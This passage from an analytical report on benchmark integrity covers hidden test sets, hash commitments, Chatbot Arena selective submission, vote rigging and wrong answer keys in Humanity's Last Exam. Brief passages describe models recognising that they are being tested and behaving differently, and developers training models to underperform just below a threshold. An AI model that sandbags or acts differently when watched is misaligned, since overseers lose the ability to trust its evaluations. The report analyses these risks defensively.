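| Human genome variant curation | Laboratories use curated variants to check sequencing technology and clinical tests | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Public safety event recognition | People struggle to monitor many cameras at once | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

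Outsiders can contest some of this without seeing any items. A detection cost function, for example, combines missed events and false alarms. Its usual form is:

cost = C_miss × P_miss × P_event + C_false × P_false × (1 − P_event)

C_miss and C_false are the weights given to the two kinds of error, P_miss and P_false are how often the system makes them, and P_event is how common events are. Suppose events appear in 1% of images. System A misses 10% of them and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other images. System B misses 30% but raises a false alarm on only 1%. If a false alarm has a weight of 1 and a miss has a weight of 10, B has the better (lower) score, 0.040 to A's 0.060. If a miss has a weight of 100, A has the better score, 0.150 to B's 0.310. A fire service could therefore make a strong objection to the ranking using only the published rules.

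It could not object that NIST had mislabelled an image. The road map includes no procedure for questioning an item and does not state whether an organisation may supply the data for a test and also enter a model in it.

The programme is also very new. At launch it had results from only one model. NIST plans four phases, without dates:

- In phase 1, it will accept very few new tests and models while it improves the process for working with outside organisations.
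- In phase 2, it will accept a small number and broaden the types of task.
- In phase 3, it will accept a large number.
- In phase 4, it will keep growing and adapt to new needs.

NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests. For now, it warns readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

The dispute over FrontierMath shows what can go wrong when one competitor has privileged access to a hidden test. Epoch AI released this set of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024 and kept nearly all of them private. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI disclosed at about the same time that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and in January 2025 it confirmed that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians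 who had written problems said they had not known about OpenAI's involvement.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, said the contract barred Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch AI should have pushed harder for transparency. Besiroglu also said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke this promise. But a developer can benefit from a hidden test without training on it, for instance by trying several versions of a model on the problems and continuing with the best one, which OpenAI's rivals could not do.

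Epoch AI responded by holding back some solutions from OpenAI, which makes memorisation easier to detect. On the hardest tier, OpenAI had 28 problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI held back another 20. Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20. Memorisation would have produced a higher success rate on the 28. The result does not rule out the subtler advantage, because choosing a model that does well on the 28 problems could also help with 20 similar ones.

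Epoch AI could have avoided much of the dispute by announcing who had access to the problems before anyone published a score.

### Renewing the items

Organisers can limit the damage from a leak by replacing the items regularly. LiveBench, a benchmark for language models, gets new questions every month, and its organisers publish the questions after use. Outsiders can then check every retired question and its answer, but only after the scores have come out. *Benchmarking is Broken* credits LiveBench with showing that replacing questions slows leakage, but objects that one research team has to keep writing them and that outsiders cannot see how that team controls their quality.

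The paper proposes to spread this work across a community, on a platform called PeerBench. Contributors and reviewers would put down a deposit that they lose if they cheat. Each test would go through five steps:

1. A contributor writes a secret test and a program to score it, and registers a digital fingerprint of both.
2. All registered models take the test straight away, and the contributor records their answers and scores.
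3. At least three randomly assigned reviewers rate the test's quality from −1 to 2.
4. The platform gives the test a weight, which determines how much it counts towards each model's score.
5. The platform later retires the test and publishes everything, including the models' answers and the reviews.

The weight depends mostly on the test's quality, but also on the contributor's reputation:

weight = max(0, 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × min(2, reputation/100))

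Quality is the reviewers' average rating, with ratings from reviewers with better reputations counting more. If a test has a quality of 1.5 and its contributor has a reputation of 100, the test's weight is 1.35. If a model scores 80% on this test and 40% on another with a weight of 0.25, its overall score is 74%, compared with an unweighted average of 60%.

*Benchmarking is Broken* offers the formula as one possible version, and the formula can produce odd results. Because a contributor's reputation is mainly the sum of their past quality ratings, 200 tests rated 1 are enough for the maximum bonus. A new test from that contributor would then have a weight of 0.25 even if reviewers rated it −0.5, well into the range for bad tests.

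The reviewers' incentives are a more serious problem. A reviewer's reputation is the correlation between their ratings and the consensus. Reviewers can see one another's ratings of the same test, so the safest strategy is to agree with everyone else. A reviewer who notices an error that the others have missed would risk their reputation by giving the test the low rating it deserves.

PeerBench also involves a tradeoff between speed and fairness. In the fairest comparison, all models take the same secret test at the same time, and the test is never reused. This requires a constant supply of good tests, and developers have to wait for the next round. The prototype instead scores new models on request, using tests already in circulation. A new model's developer may have received the same questions when an earlier model took them, so the model's first score may be too high until those tests are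 retired. The case for PeerBench rests on its design, and no experiment has yet shown that it resists contamination better than LiveBench.

### Committing to items without revealing them

The fingerprint in the first step is a hash commitment, and any benchmark with hidden items can use one. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number. Changing one comma in the file changes about half of the bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that produce the same number. The commitment is:

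fingerprint = SHA-256(items + answers + random string)

The organiser uses it in four steps:

1. Before testing, it puts the items, the answers and a long random string in one file and publishes the fingerprint.
2. It tests the models and publishes their scores.
3. When the items retire, it publishes the whole file.
4. Anyone can calculate the file's fingerprint and compare it with the one published earlier.

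If the two match, the organiser has not changed the items or answers since publishing the fingerprint. It could not, for example, have changed the answer key after seeing a favoured model do badly.

The random string prevents outsiders from guessing the answer and checking it against the fingerprint. Suppose a file contains one item, and an outsider knows its wording and that the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Without the random string, the outsider could calculate all 1,000 possible fingerprints and see which one matched. With a random string of 256 bits, there are 2²⁵⁶ possible strings to try for each answer.

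With a separate fingerprint for every item, the organiser can reveal a sample and keep the rest secret. PeerBench would use a public source of randomness to choose the sample, so that a dishonest contributor could not reveal only unaltered items. The sample has to be fairly large to catch a small number of altered items. If an organiser altered 5 of 500 items and revealed a random 50, the chance of exposing at least one altered item would be about 41%. If it altered 50 items, the chance would be over 99%.

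A matching fingerprint does not prove that the answer key is right or that the items were secret. If Epoch AI had published a fingerprint of FrontierMath in November 2024, it would have matched without revealing OpenAI's access. To check that the organiser used these items in the test and marked the models' answers correctly, outsiders also need the models' recorded answers and the scoring program.

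An organiser could also publish fingerprints of ten different tests and later reveal only the one with the most convenient results. A protocol should therefore allow only one commitment per test, set a date for revealing the file, and withdraw the scores if the organiser misses that date.

### Testing when both sides have secrets

A developer may refuse to hand over its model, while the owner of a test refuses to send the items to the developer's servers. One solution is a secure enclave, a sealed area of a processor that even the computer's owner cannot look inside. A test in an enclave has four steps:

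1. Both sides inspect the evaluation program and agree on what it will output.
2. The enclave loads the program and produces a signed fingerprint of it, which both sides check.
3. The developer sends the model and the test owner sends the items, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed output, such as the total score.

Other methods rely on cryptography alone. Each side splits its secret numbers into random-looking shares, and the computers calculate with the shares. Neither side has to trust a chip maker, but the calculation is usually far too slow for a large model.

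The US government is studying such arrangements. In March 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops open-source software for secure computing between organisations. According to NIST's *Announcement* (2026), the two organisations will look for ways to run rigorous evaluations when data, models or benchmarks have to stay confidential, and the results will inform voluntary standards. The agreement does not set up a service that developers can use.

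If the evaluation program is public, the signed fingerprint gives outsiders good evidence that the organiser ran that program, but no information about the quality of the items. An enclave can also make a test harder to check. METR's protocol requires reading the transcripts of failed runs, which nobody can do if the enclave releases only the total score. The two sides could agree to let an independent reviewer read the transcripts, but then they would have to trust the reviewer.

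### The classified benchmark in Executive Order 14409

The US government's test of AI models' hacking abilities is more secret than any of these. President Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Next Web reports that the threshold is also classified and that the government shares it with developers only "as appropriate". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it as authority for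 a mandatory licence.

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the order but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. The test items may also be dangerous, since a realistic hacking test could include working attacks on real software. A developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it.

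The main objection is that companies cannot challenge what they cannot read. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that a developer needs a written explanation of the evidence and reasoning, with narrow redactions for national security, and a way to appeal to another authority. The order provides for neither. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients that they might not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and that the public would have no chance to comment on the criteria.

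The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* disputes that the scheme is voluntary in practice, which would weaken the argument that it needs no appeal process. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The think tank is a strong critic of the administration. Export controls are also a separate power, so these events do not show that the benchmark itself restricts releases, but they give developers good reason to worry about the consequences of refusing to take part.

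The security argument also does not apply to everything the government has withheld. The framework that explains how developers take part is unpublished but not classified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, so they know more about the rules than their smaller rivals do. The Information reports that officials withheld key documents from the nonprofit that sued for them, despite a September agreement with it. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear in mid-October which models the framework covered.

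Outside experts with security clearance could check the benchmark without making it public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres do not depend on money from AI developers, but they work under contract to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

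### A public tier, and the comparison with cryptography

Another proposal, from Taylor (2026) in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, is for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to add a public tier of evaluations and leave the classified test in place. Federal agencies could then require evidence from this tier when they buy AI systems, including what the evaluators checked, how they checked it and how uncertain the results are. Taylor set up the centre and now runs an AI company.

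Taylor would start with biodefence, child safety and ways to trace the origin of synthetic material. The order's benchmark is about hacking, so at first the public tier would not help a company trying to dispute its classified result. The centre may also be unable to publish anything. It has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and its officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

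De Mooy addresses the threshold more directly, suggesting a public screen for AI based on computing power or capability, so that developers can tell whether they face a review. Classified tests would then decide the outcome. US export controls have long worked in a similar way: the government publishes limits, such as encryption key length, but keeps its assessment methods classified.

Taylor responds to the objection that a public test shows adversaries what to evade by arguing that cryptographers settled this question decades ago. The algorithms that protect US federal systems are public, and NIST chose its newest ones, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, in an open process. Openness helped in that case, because two researchers at KU Leuven broke one of the candidates, SIKE, in 2022, before NIST had made it a standard. Their attack took about an hour on a single processor core.

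Cryptographers can publish an algorithm because its security depends on the key, a random number the user keeps secret. A benchmark's rules are like the algorithm, and its items are like the key. The comparison is therefore a good argument for publishing the kinds of ability the government tests, the evidence it requires and how it reaches a decision, but not for publishing the items.

The comparison with cryptography is imperfect even for the rules. Publishing a sound encryption algorithm does not weaken it, but a developer that knows a benchmark's rules can train for them, which makes the score less informative. Test items are also much harder to replace than a key, because a computer can generate a new key almost instantly, while experts may need months to write a new set of hacking tasks.

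Public thresholds are riskier for AI than they were for encryption. In the 1990s, US companies sold software abroad with 40-bit keys to stay within the export limit, which suited the government because 40-bit keys are weak. But a model that scores just below a public threshold may still be capable, since its developer could have trained it to do badly on that type of test.

Taylor's other example is FIPS 140, the standard under which NIST has validated cryptographic products since 1995. A laboratory can check an encryption product against an exact specification, because a given key and message must always produce the same output. No such specification exists for how good a model can safely be at hacking. Outsiders could argue about a published threshold, but they could not verify it the way they can verify an encrypted message.

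Cryptography also shows that publication is not enough. In 2006, NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the NSA had promoted. The following year, two researchers at Microsoft showed that whoever chose its constants could have built in a back door. NIST did not withdraw the generator until 2014, after leaked NSA documents had revived suspicion of a back door.

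## Rules for submitting results, and how rankings are gamed

A developer can still submit many versions of a model and publish only the best score when the test items are hidden. This practice, called selective submission, misleads readers even if the organisers run every test correctly.

The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that started in 2023 and now goes by the name Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which works like the Rasch model but sets two AI models against each other instead of a model against an item:

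P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(A − B)/400))

A model with a 20-point lead should win about 53% of votes, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and the operators' reply

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers, between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some developers tested several unreleased versions under code names and published only the score of the version they chose. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The researchers identified the developers by asking the anonymous models who had made them, so some of these counts may be wrong. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

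Developers also get users' prompts from the site, and some get far more than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. The data is valuable because users repeat prompts. In one sample, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

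To estimate the value of the data, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from Arena. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, respectively. Their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, did not improve, so the gain seems specific to the kind of prompt Arena users write.

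Arena denied favouring anyone, replying that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. It also objected that ArenaHard uses a language model, not human votes, to judge answers. This objection is fair, because the training experiment shows that Arena data helps on prompts like Arena's but doesn't show how many places a model would gain on the real leaderboard.

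The two sides disagreed most about how much a developer gains by testing many versions. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation, but their paper gives two different results for it, a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena replied that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

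### The best of 27 equally good models

If 27 versions of a model are equally good and their measured scores differ only through random error that follows a bell curve, the highest score will be on average 2.0 standard errors above the mean. The table converts this into points for standard errors of 5 and 11 points. A standard error of 5 points is roughly what a model has after 3,000 votes, and 11 points is typical after about 1,000.

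| Versions tested | Expected lift of the best one | In points, if the standard error is 5 | In points, if it is 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 standard errors | 4 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 25 |

Arena's estimate of an 11-point lift from testing 50 versions therefore looks about right for luck alone after 3,000 votes. The lift is larger when developers choose between versions after fewer votes.

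Even a small increase in score can change a model's ranking. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly pointed out that the gap was within the margins of error. But a developer that can publish the higher score and drop the lower one gains those four places without improving its model.

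The effect can also put the wrong model first. Suppose model A's true score is 1200 and model B's is 1210, and each measured score has a standard error of 10. If each developer submits one version, A ranks first about 24% of the time. If A's developer instead tests 27 equally good versions and publishes the one that scores highest, A ranks first about 81% of the time.

In practice some versions are better than others, and Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is a benefit. This is correct to the extent that the winning version scores higher because it is better. If the versions' true scores vary as much as the random errors do, half of the winner's expected lead over the average version is real and half is luck.

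New votes help separate the winner's quality from its luck, because the luck does not carry over to them. Suppose luck raises the score of the best of 27 models by 10 points over its first 3,000 votes, and the model then collects another 2,000. If the site pools all 5,000 votes, about 6 of those points remain. If it counts only the new votes, the expected gain from luck is zero.

### What Arena has changed

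In May 2025, LMArena (now Arena) began marking a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The mark stayed until the released model had 2,000 new votes. By April 2026, the rule covered every model that had gone through anonymous testing, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. The table compares that policy with the five recommendations in *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

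| Recommendation | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested, with no withdrawals | Not adopted. Developers get the results privately and may withdraw a version |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Not adopted. Developers may test several, if the site has room |
| Retire proprietary and open models at equal rates | Not adopted |
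| Choose pairings that reduce uncertainty fastest | Partly. Public models usually have equal chances, but new and leading ones may appear more often |
| List every retired model | Adopted |

Arena uses the new mark to warn readers about selective submission, but does not specify in the policy whether it drops the earlier votes once enough new ones have come in. If it keeps them, some of the increase due to luck remains in the score.

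Outsiders may also have less data to check this with. The 2025 policy promised to release all the votes behind the leaderboard. The 2026 policy promises only "a fraction of the data", though that could still include every vote.

### Repeated submission to one test set

A developer that keeps submitting to the same test can also learn something about the hidden answers from its scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how a developer could exploit this even with random answers. For example, it could submit 400 sets of random answers to 4,000 yes/no items, keep the sets that score slightly above 50% by luck, and combine them by majority vote. The combined answers would score about 57% on this test and 50% on any other.

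The authors' remedy, the Ladder, limits what participants can learn. In the version for practical use, the organiser handles each submission in four steps:

1. It scores the submission on the hidden items without telling the participant the result.
2. It compares the submission with the participant's previous best, item by item, and calculates the standard error of the difference.
3. If the new submission is better by more than one standard error, it publishes the new score.
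4. Otherwise it shows the old score again.

On a test of 4,000 items, if two submissions differ in correctness on 10% of them, the new one must score more than half a percentage point higher to count as a clear improvement. A participant who makes a tiny change learns only that it was not a clear improvement.

With k submissions and n items, an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow in proportion to √(k/n), while the Ladder's grows no faster than (log k/n)^(1/3). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by 10 and the second by about 1.26. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) later found a randomised version of the Ladder whose error shrinks faster as the test gets longer.

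The Ladder also seems to do little harm to honest participants. Blum and Hardt replayed through it 1,785 submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions. The final ranking was very close to Kaggle's, and the differences were not statistically significant.

However, the usual set-up assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. The Ladder also cannot remove luck from the best submission's score. Blum and Hardt prove that no method can guarantee an error much smaller than √(log k/n), even if participants choose all their submissions in advance, as in the example of the 27 equally good models.

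### Less overfitting than researchers feared

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) warned that scores on Kaggle's reused test sets were often significantly higher than scores on fresh data. Later studies were more reassuring. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for almost a decade, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, which contains small images.

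Recht and colleagues conclude that these losses probably arose because the new images were slightly harder, rather than from severe overfitting. The newest models had had the most opportunity to adapt to the old tests, yet they generally lost the least, and the ranking stayed almost the same. Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and final rankings in machine learning competitions and likewise found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

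One possible reason is that image benchmarks often have many possible answers, which makes their scores harder to exploit, as *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues. ImageNet has 1,000 categories. A yes/no test of a language model would have less of this protection. Another possible reason, suggested by Blum and Hardt, is that researchers who use the test only to check whether a new model clearly beats their last one are already following something like the Ladder.

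In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (October 2026), Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert examined a more direct form of overfitting, which is using the test itself to choose a model's training settings. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks and compared this practice with choosing settings on separate validation data. Tuning on the test inflated scores on every benchmark, though often by less than other sources of noise, and the ranking barely changed as long as every model had the same advantage. The comparison is unfair when only some developers tune on the test. Fregonara and colleagues cite a study in which one deliberately tuned model climbed into the top ranks of a set of drug-research leaderboards.

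Reusing a test therefore threatens a ranking more when some developers have more access to it than others. Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers and small language models, so it offers limited reassurance about commercial chatbots.

### Rigged votes

Outsiders can also change a leaderboard based on public votes. In simulations of Chatbot Arena, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that 381 rigged votes were enough to move the lowest-ranked model it considered up four places. Moving the fifth-place model up four places took 3,127. Low-ranked models are easier to move because they usually have fewer genuine votes.

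*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of manipulation on about 100,000 public votes from the site. Each could raise a model by up to 15 or 20 places, and a combination could raise one by up to 45. The largest rises required manipulating up to about 10% of the votes, but a rise of two or three places often took less than 2%. The live site has millions of votes, so an attacker would need to manipulate more votes there.

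LMArena's 2025 policy lists several defences against vote rigging, including bot detection, a daily limit on votes from each IP address and a delay before results appear. These make rigging harder, but readers cannot tell how many false votes were counted.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, propose publishing a number, called the corruption tolerance, with each claim in a ranking. For example, a leaderboard would state that A is better than B unless more than 300 of the votes comparing them are corrupt.

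The method works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets a small part of it on A at every vote. In one simple version, each win for A multiplies the gambler's money by 1.05 and each loss multiplies it by 0.95. If A were no better than B and all the votes were genuine, the chance of ever reaching $20 would be at most 5%. A forged vote can multiply the money by no more than 1.05. If K is the gambler's money, the tolerance is:

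tolerance = log(K/20)/log(1.05), rounded down

If A wins 2,750 of 5,000 votes with no ties, the gambler ends up with about $141 million, and the tolerance is 323 forged votes. If an attacker can change genuine votes after seeing them, each altered vote can do about twice as much damage, so the tolerance falls to 157. Khosravi and Huo combine 14 bet sizes because the best size depends on how far apart the models are.

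On 1.8 million real Arena votes, the ranking of clearly separated pairs of models could withstand about 1,300 to 2,000 forged votes. The method could not establish that GPT-4o was better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it had to support claims about every pair at once. On five well-known benchmarks with fixed items, it could not establish which of the top two models was better.

A reader cannot tell from the tolerance whether anyone has rigged the votes, and still has to judge whether 2,000 false votes are plausible. The tolerance also does not correct for differences between genuine voters and a buyer's own users. But it is much more informative than a rank alone, and a platform that already has the votes can calculate it with little extra work.

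### When a model recognises the test

The model itself may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. In the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a report on the model's safety and abilities, OpenAI reported more signs that the model detected it was being evaluated, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026).

A model that solves a hard mathematics problem without seeing the answer has shown that it can solve it, even if it recognised that it was being tested. Good behaviour in a safety test is weaker evidence, because a model that recognises the test might behave differently in ordinary use. A low score on a test of a dangerous ability may also understate what the model can do.

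A protocol should therefore limit such claims to the test conditions. An evaluator can report that a model gave unsafe answers to 2% of the test prompts, but claiming that it gives unsafe answers 2% of the time also requires evidence from ordinary use. Evaluators should also report how often the transcripts show signs that the model recognised the test, and whether results differ in those runs. This rate is a minimum, since a model may recognise a test without showing it.

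### Four submission rules

Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science researchers and found that nearly all distrusted leaderboards yet still used them as a rough guide. The sample is very small, but the finding suggests that organisers need to do more than warn readers about doubtful rankings. The evidence on gaming supports four rules for submissions.

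The first is registration before testing. A developer would give the organiser the exact version of the model, its settings and the planned number of runs. Readers could then allow for the number of versions tested. For example, to be 95% confident about all of 27 versions, an evaluator needs intervals of about ±3.1 standard errors instead of ±1.96. Khosravi and Huo calculate that choosing among 27 versions can reduce the number of forged votes a claim can withstand by about 35. Correcting for this choice requires knowing the number of versions in advance.

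Registration takes staff time and can reveal a company's plans. To reveal less, the organiser could publish only a fingerprint of each entry until the model's release. A more serious problem is that registration is hard to enforce, because anyone can run a public benchmark privately a hundred times before registering a run. The rule therefore works best for tests with hidden items or live votes.

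The second rule is to publish every registered run, including the failures. Developers then can't hide a bad score, and readers can see how much the versions varied. However, developers may stop testing early versions in public if rivals and journalists can see the results. Arena argues that companies would then compare these versions privately, without feedback from ordinary users. Organisers could partly address this concern by publishing the scores under code names when the final model comes out.

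On a live leaderboard, it may be better to allow private testing but rank the released model only on new votes. This removes the part of the score that was due to luck without exposing the prototypes, but not the advantage of having seen more users' prompts. A benchmark with fixed items can't collect new votes, so its organisers need to either require full publication or use a fresh set of items.

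The third rule is a cap on attempts, which limits both luck and what a developer can learn about the test. But cutting the number of versions from 27 to 3 reduces the expected lift from 2.0 to 0.85 standard errors, so more than 40% of it still remains. A cap also penalises companies that make many different models, and small teams that use up attempts on software faults. Organisers could exempt runs that crash before producing a score. They would have to count attempts by company, as Singh and colleagues recommend, because a developer could otherwise get round a per-model limit by renaming the model.

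The fourth rule is that the tested model must match the released one. In April 2025, LMArena said that Meta had customised the version of Llama 4 Maverick on its leaderboard to appeal to human voters (statement quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the public version separately. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now requires written confirmation that the tested and released models are identical if a developer wants a leaderboard score before general release. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

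This rule could discourage a developer from fixing a safety problem shortly before release. A fairer version would allow the fix but mark the score as preliminary until a retest. It is also difficult to check that the released model matches the tested one when a company offers it only over the internet. Anyone can compare the files of an open-weight model, but for a closed model the organiser can only repeat part of the test after release.

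## Challenging and correcting a test or a result

Developers can follow every submission rule and still end up in the wrong order because the organisers made a mistake. Suppose models A and B take a test of 500 items. A matches the answer key on 470 of them (94.0%) and B on 465 (93.0%), so A ranks first. An audit then finds that the key is wrong on 25 items. A had matched the wrong key on 15 of these, and B on only 3. After the organisers remove the 25 items, the scores are:

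A = (470 − 15)/(500 − 25) = 455/475, or 95.8%

B = (465 − 3)/(500 − 25) = 462/475, or 97.3%

B now ranks first, because the wrong answer keys had given A 12 more undeserved points than B, and A had led by five. Only one key in 20 was wrong. A may have matched so many wrong keys because it had memorised them, in which case the audit has also found evidence of contamination. Or A may share a misconception with the people who wrote the items.

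The new ranking is also uncertain. A missed 20 of the remaining items and B missed 13. B's lead is statistically significant at the 5% level, by an exact sign test, only if A also missed at least 12 of the 13 items that B missed. The organisers should publish the corrected scores with their uncertainty.

They also have to choose between removing the faulty items and re-marking them with a corrected key. With a corrected key, A could gain up to 10 points from the 25 items and B up to 22. This choice can affect the ranking, so the protocol should specify the method before anyone objects.

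### Four things a challenger can dispute

An objection can concern an item (for example, a wrong answer key), a run, the scoring rule or the claim drawn from the score. Each kind of objection needs different evidence.

| Object | Example of an objection | Evidence the challenger needs | Correction if the objection succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item or answer key | The key says 4, but the right answer is 5 | The item, its key and a proof or source for the other answer | Remove the item or mark it again, for every model |
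| Run | The software crashed and recorded empty answers | Logs and settings, or a repeat run with a clearly different result | Retract the run and repeat it |
| Scoring rule | Refusals should not count as wrong | The rule, and item-level results that show how much it matters | Publish scores under both rules, and change the rule for the next round |
| Claim | A high score does not show that the model is fit to screen job applicants | The exact claim, and a gap between it and what the test covers | Narrow or withdraw the claim |

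Organisers should be slower to change a scoring rule than to correct an answer key. A wrong answer in the key is an error no matter who benefits from it, but reasonable people can disagree about how to score refusals. If organisers change the rule after seeing the scores, they may in effect be choosing the winner.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known dispute over an answer key concerns *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. It is a different test from Humanity's First Exam, the benchmark of easy tasks by Kelly and colleagues. In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, using independent experts and one of its own agents to search the literature.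 According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on how one read the question.

One test question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the answer key listed oganesson. FutureHouse objected that physicists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, that these lasted milliseconds, and that the element is probably not a gas. This is a good model for objecting to a test question, because a referee can check the objection against published work without trusting FutureHouse.

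The error rate is high partly because the makers accepted a question only if leading models failed it. A model that correctly answers a question with a wrong answer key appears to fail, so the question is accepted. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed questions have wrong keys, and the models match the key on 80% of the sound questions and none of the faulty ones. The filter then keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, which raises the error rate from 5% to 21%. Expert review should catch these errors, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

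Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Community Feedback Expansion* describes a bounty the exam's makers offered for reports of significant errors, judged on their validity, relevance and effect on the dataset's quality. The bounty closed on 21 March 2025, about four months before FutureHouse published its audit. After the audit, Phan and colleagues ran their own check and revised their paper. They reported an expert disagreement rate of about 18% on a health-focused subset, and 25% with a set-up close to FutureHouse's.

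The difference between 18% and 29% is not very important, since both figures are far larger than the gap between most leading models. If 18% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly will score about 82%. However, disagreement among experts does not always mean that a key is wrong, and no outside referee decided which estimate was better. The makers judged an objection to their own test, and FutureHouse itself vetted the smaller set of questions it released.

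Neither error rate shows whether the ranking of models was wrong. To find out, someone would have to recalculate the scores without the disputed items, as in the example of A and B. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam* provides some of the necessary data, with item-by-item results for 19 models on 1,792 questions. But only 39% of the model-question pairs have a result, so two models may have few questions in common.

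### Retracted runs and refusals in an Iraqi benchmark

A run can go wrong even if every item is sound. *Mizan* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026) reports a good example of how to correct one. Mizan is Iraq's national benchmark for language models, with one track on Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, and one on Iraqi Arabic and Iraqi civic matters. The pilot tested 27 models on 190 automatically marked items.

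After the first results came out, leaderboard charts showed that two models scored close to zero on one track. One of them scored below random chance there but did well on the other track. This is a strong sign of a technical fault, because even guessing earns some points. A model guessing on 40 questions with four options each would get them all wrong only about once in 100,000 attempts.

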